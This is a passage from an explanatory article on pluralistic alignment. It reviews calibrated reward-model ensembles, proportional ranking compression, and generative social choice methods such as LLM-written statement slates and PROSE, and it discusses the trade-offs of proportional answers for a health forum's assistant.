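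On the general prompts, ordinary DPO was nearly as proportional for expertise and somewhat less so for style. GPT-4.1 also sorted the models' answers into groups, and Kim and colleagues say that errors in this step made the effect of β less clear. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method can scale.

### A small set of reward models that splits like the group

Kim and colleagues' method assigns probabilities to a list of responses, but it doesn't produce a consistent point of view that could answer many questions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models, each with a weight, so that the models' disagreements match the group's. If 55% of people prefer one response to another, reward models with 55% of the total weight should prefer it too. They call such a set of models pairwise calibrated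 and measure its error as the average squared difference between the two percentages.

Two reward models are enough to represent the forum. One has weight 0.55 and ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.45 and ranks them B, C, A. Developers could train a version of the assistant on each model. They could then show users both versions' answers, choose the version that suits a particular user, or pick a version at random according to the weights.

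The method needs several people's labels on each pair but no record of who gave them, so it can't recover the real camps. If every pairwise vote among responses A, B and C is a tie, two models that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A are perfectly calibrated, and so are six models with the six possible rankings. A model picked at random from the two would never rank B first, while one picked from the six would do so a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that only richer data, such as people's favorites among several responses, could distinguish these cases.

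Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the developer knows every pairwise share, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. However, a small set of models can come close. If we drew k members at random and could use their true rewards, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the typical error would be 10 percentage points or less, regardless of the community's size.

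In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time. They train the first on the observed vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat. They tested this on four datasets that averaged between 3.5 and 10 labels per pair. Three datasets used labels from human annotators, and one used labels from model-based scores. Sets of two to four reward models, built on Llama-3-8B, had lower error on new prompts than is possible for any single model that always sides with one response. The gains levelled off at about six models.

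That baseline is rather easy to beat, because a model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.45² on a 55/45 pair. The comparison leaves out an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which predicts a percentage and could be much closer. The test shows that a few reward models can reproduce a group's divisions fairly well. Halpern and colleagues didn't fine-tune a language model on each reward model. To check that the reward models differed, they had each one rank 100 responses to 50 prompts.

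They also prove that developers can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. This would help if one of the models rewarded something most people find abhorrent, but it could also leave a small camp unrepresented. In a forum split 98 to 2 between the same two rankings, the smaller camp's model disagrees with a random member about 49 times as often as the larger camp's. It would count as an outlier under most settings, even though it describes real members accurately.

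The number of models also limits which camps get one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to replace n people's full rankings with k representative ones. Under its pairwise standard, if at least t × n/k people prefer one response to another, at least t of the k rankings must agree. With 100 forum members and two rankings, a preference needs 50 supporters to be guaranteed a place. Two copies of the ranking A, B, C would therefore meet the standard, and the 45 members in the smaller camp would have no representative. With three rankings, both camps must have at least one.

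Halpern and colleagues prove that whenever k is at least 2 and there are at least k + 2 people, this standard is impossible to meet for some populations. It can always be met if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the responses can be placed on a line so that each person likes a response less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The forum's rankings are single-peaked when responses are ordered by how many numbers they contain. Two other standards can always be met. One concerns how often each response appears near the top of the rankings, and the other protects blocs of people who put the same set of responses first. But if the representatives must be real members' rankings, as in a citizens' panel, none of the three standards can be met for some populations.

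### Five statements for a hundred people

Someone who receives one answer from a lottery doesn't learn that the group is divided. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that instead turns many people's written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that each express one viewpoint. The Habermas Machine looks for a single statement that everyone can endorse, but the statements in a slate can contradict one another.

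The process sends a language model two kinds of query. A discriminative query is a request to predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query is a request for the statement that maximizes the r-th highest rating in a set of people. If r equals the size of the set, this is the statement that does best for the least satisfied person. If r is 1, only one person needs to rate the statement highly.

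With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process therefore repeats three steps:

1. A generative query finds the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the people who remain.
2. Discriminative queries identify the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. The process assigns the statement to those 20 and removes them.

If the language model answered every query perfectly, the slate would satisfy balanced justified representation. Under this axiom, no 20 people can all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all of their assigned statements fall below it. Suppose such a coalition existed. When the first of its members was removed, the whole coalition was still present, so the generative query could have returned the coalition's statement. The statement it did return must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating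 at or above the level. The removed member was among the 20 who rated that statement highest, so their assigned statement reached the level, which contradicts the assumption.

A large community may produce more text than a language model can read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that the guarantee can still hold with high probability if each generative query covers a random sample of people. The required sample size depends on how complex people's preferences are and on the number of statements, but not on the size of the community.

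The researchers tried the process on abortion policy in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents, balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election, answered open questions and rated five example statements. The median participant took 26 minutes and gave far more information than a few comparisons would provide. GPT-4o then answered the queries. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time. It was poor at finding people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers grouped people with a clustering algorithm and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster.

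A new sample of 100 people rated how well each of the resulting statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Generated slate | Slate from a single GPT-4o prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
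| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of 100 real people who hadn't contributed to the slate, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, which is a strong result. It helps that each person could be represented by whichever of five contrasting statements suited them. Three statements favored abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

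The advantage over the single prompt is small enough to be due to chance, so the extra steps added little to the ratings in this pilot. Both slates also passed a partial test of the axiom. A violation needs 20 people who would all have done better with the same statement from the other slate. The largest such group was five people for the generated slate and nine for the single prompt's. The main benefit of the extra steps is a guarantee that people can check. Fish and colleagues propose having participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

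### PROSE and the budget of words

A slate with a fixed number of statements can be very long, and five statements may be too few for a varied group. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words instead. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so 20 people who agree can add a 40-word statement. The process starts at the highest level of approval and adds any statement whose supporters control enough words to cover its length. When it finds no more, it lowers the required level.

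Their guarantee also allows for mistakes by the language model. Suppose its predicted ratings are off by at most one level, and it always finds a statement with at least 80% as many supporters as the best one of that length. A slower version of the process then ensures that no group 25% larger than the normal requirement is underserved by more than two levels. Boehmer and colleagues prove that this guarantee can't be improved much. But nobody knows how large GPT-4o's errors are on a new topic, so a community can't tell how strong its guarantee is.

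PROSE, the working version, needs only a piece of text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with clustering, two single-prompt methods and a version that wrote five statements of any length. They used a separate GPT-4o prompt to rate, from 1 to 6, how well each person's assigned statement matched their text.

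| Data | PROSE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 3.28 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Bowling Green suggestions | 3.54 | 3.06 |

PROSE had the highest average every time, and 14 of its 16 leads over individual alternatives were statistically significant. The five-statement version scored lower, even though its slates were two to three times as long, because some people had no statement close to their view.

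No person rated these slates, and GPT-4o both ran PROSE and judged the results. GPT-4o's ratings in the two roles correlated fairly weakly, which makes it less likely that PROSE was simply optimizing for its own judge, but also means that at least one set is an unreliable guide to what people think. PROSE's slates are therefore less well tested than the abortion slate, but the method suits a forum better because members have already written plenty of posts.

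### What proportionality costs

On average, a proportional lottery satisfies fewer people than the majority's choice does. If the forum's assistant always gives A, 55% of users get the response they prefer between A and B. If it gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, a random user gets the preferred one only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). In a forum split 90/10, the figure falls from 90% to 82%. The lottery's average utility lies between those of A and B, so it can't exceed the better of the two. But both camps get the response they prefer some of the time, and a small shift in opinion no longer flips the assistant's behavior.

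That trade makes sense for story ideas, where people want variety, but it is harder to justify for advice. Someone who asks the forum's assistant the same question twice would get two different answers about half the time. If a tenth of the members favored crash diets, about one answer in ten could recommend them, including to members recovering from an eating disorder. Most members would reject that answer, and a tenth of the forum wanting it is a poor reason to give it to the rest. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on calibrated rewards that matching the population may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

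Tailoring each response to the user avoids much of this problem, but the assistant has to know what the user wants. Crash dieters would also get what they ask for, so the moderators would still need rules that apply to everyone.

A slate doesn't give anyone a random answer, and it could show the moderators that their members hold two or three distinct views and roughly how common each one is. But it doesn't determine whether the assistant should give calorie targets by default. The moderators could have the assistant present the main views and let users choose, but this would become tiresome if it did so for every question. To set a single default, they would need a majority vote, a welfare function or a compromise that both camps accept, and the slate would help mainly by giving them better options to vote on.
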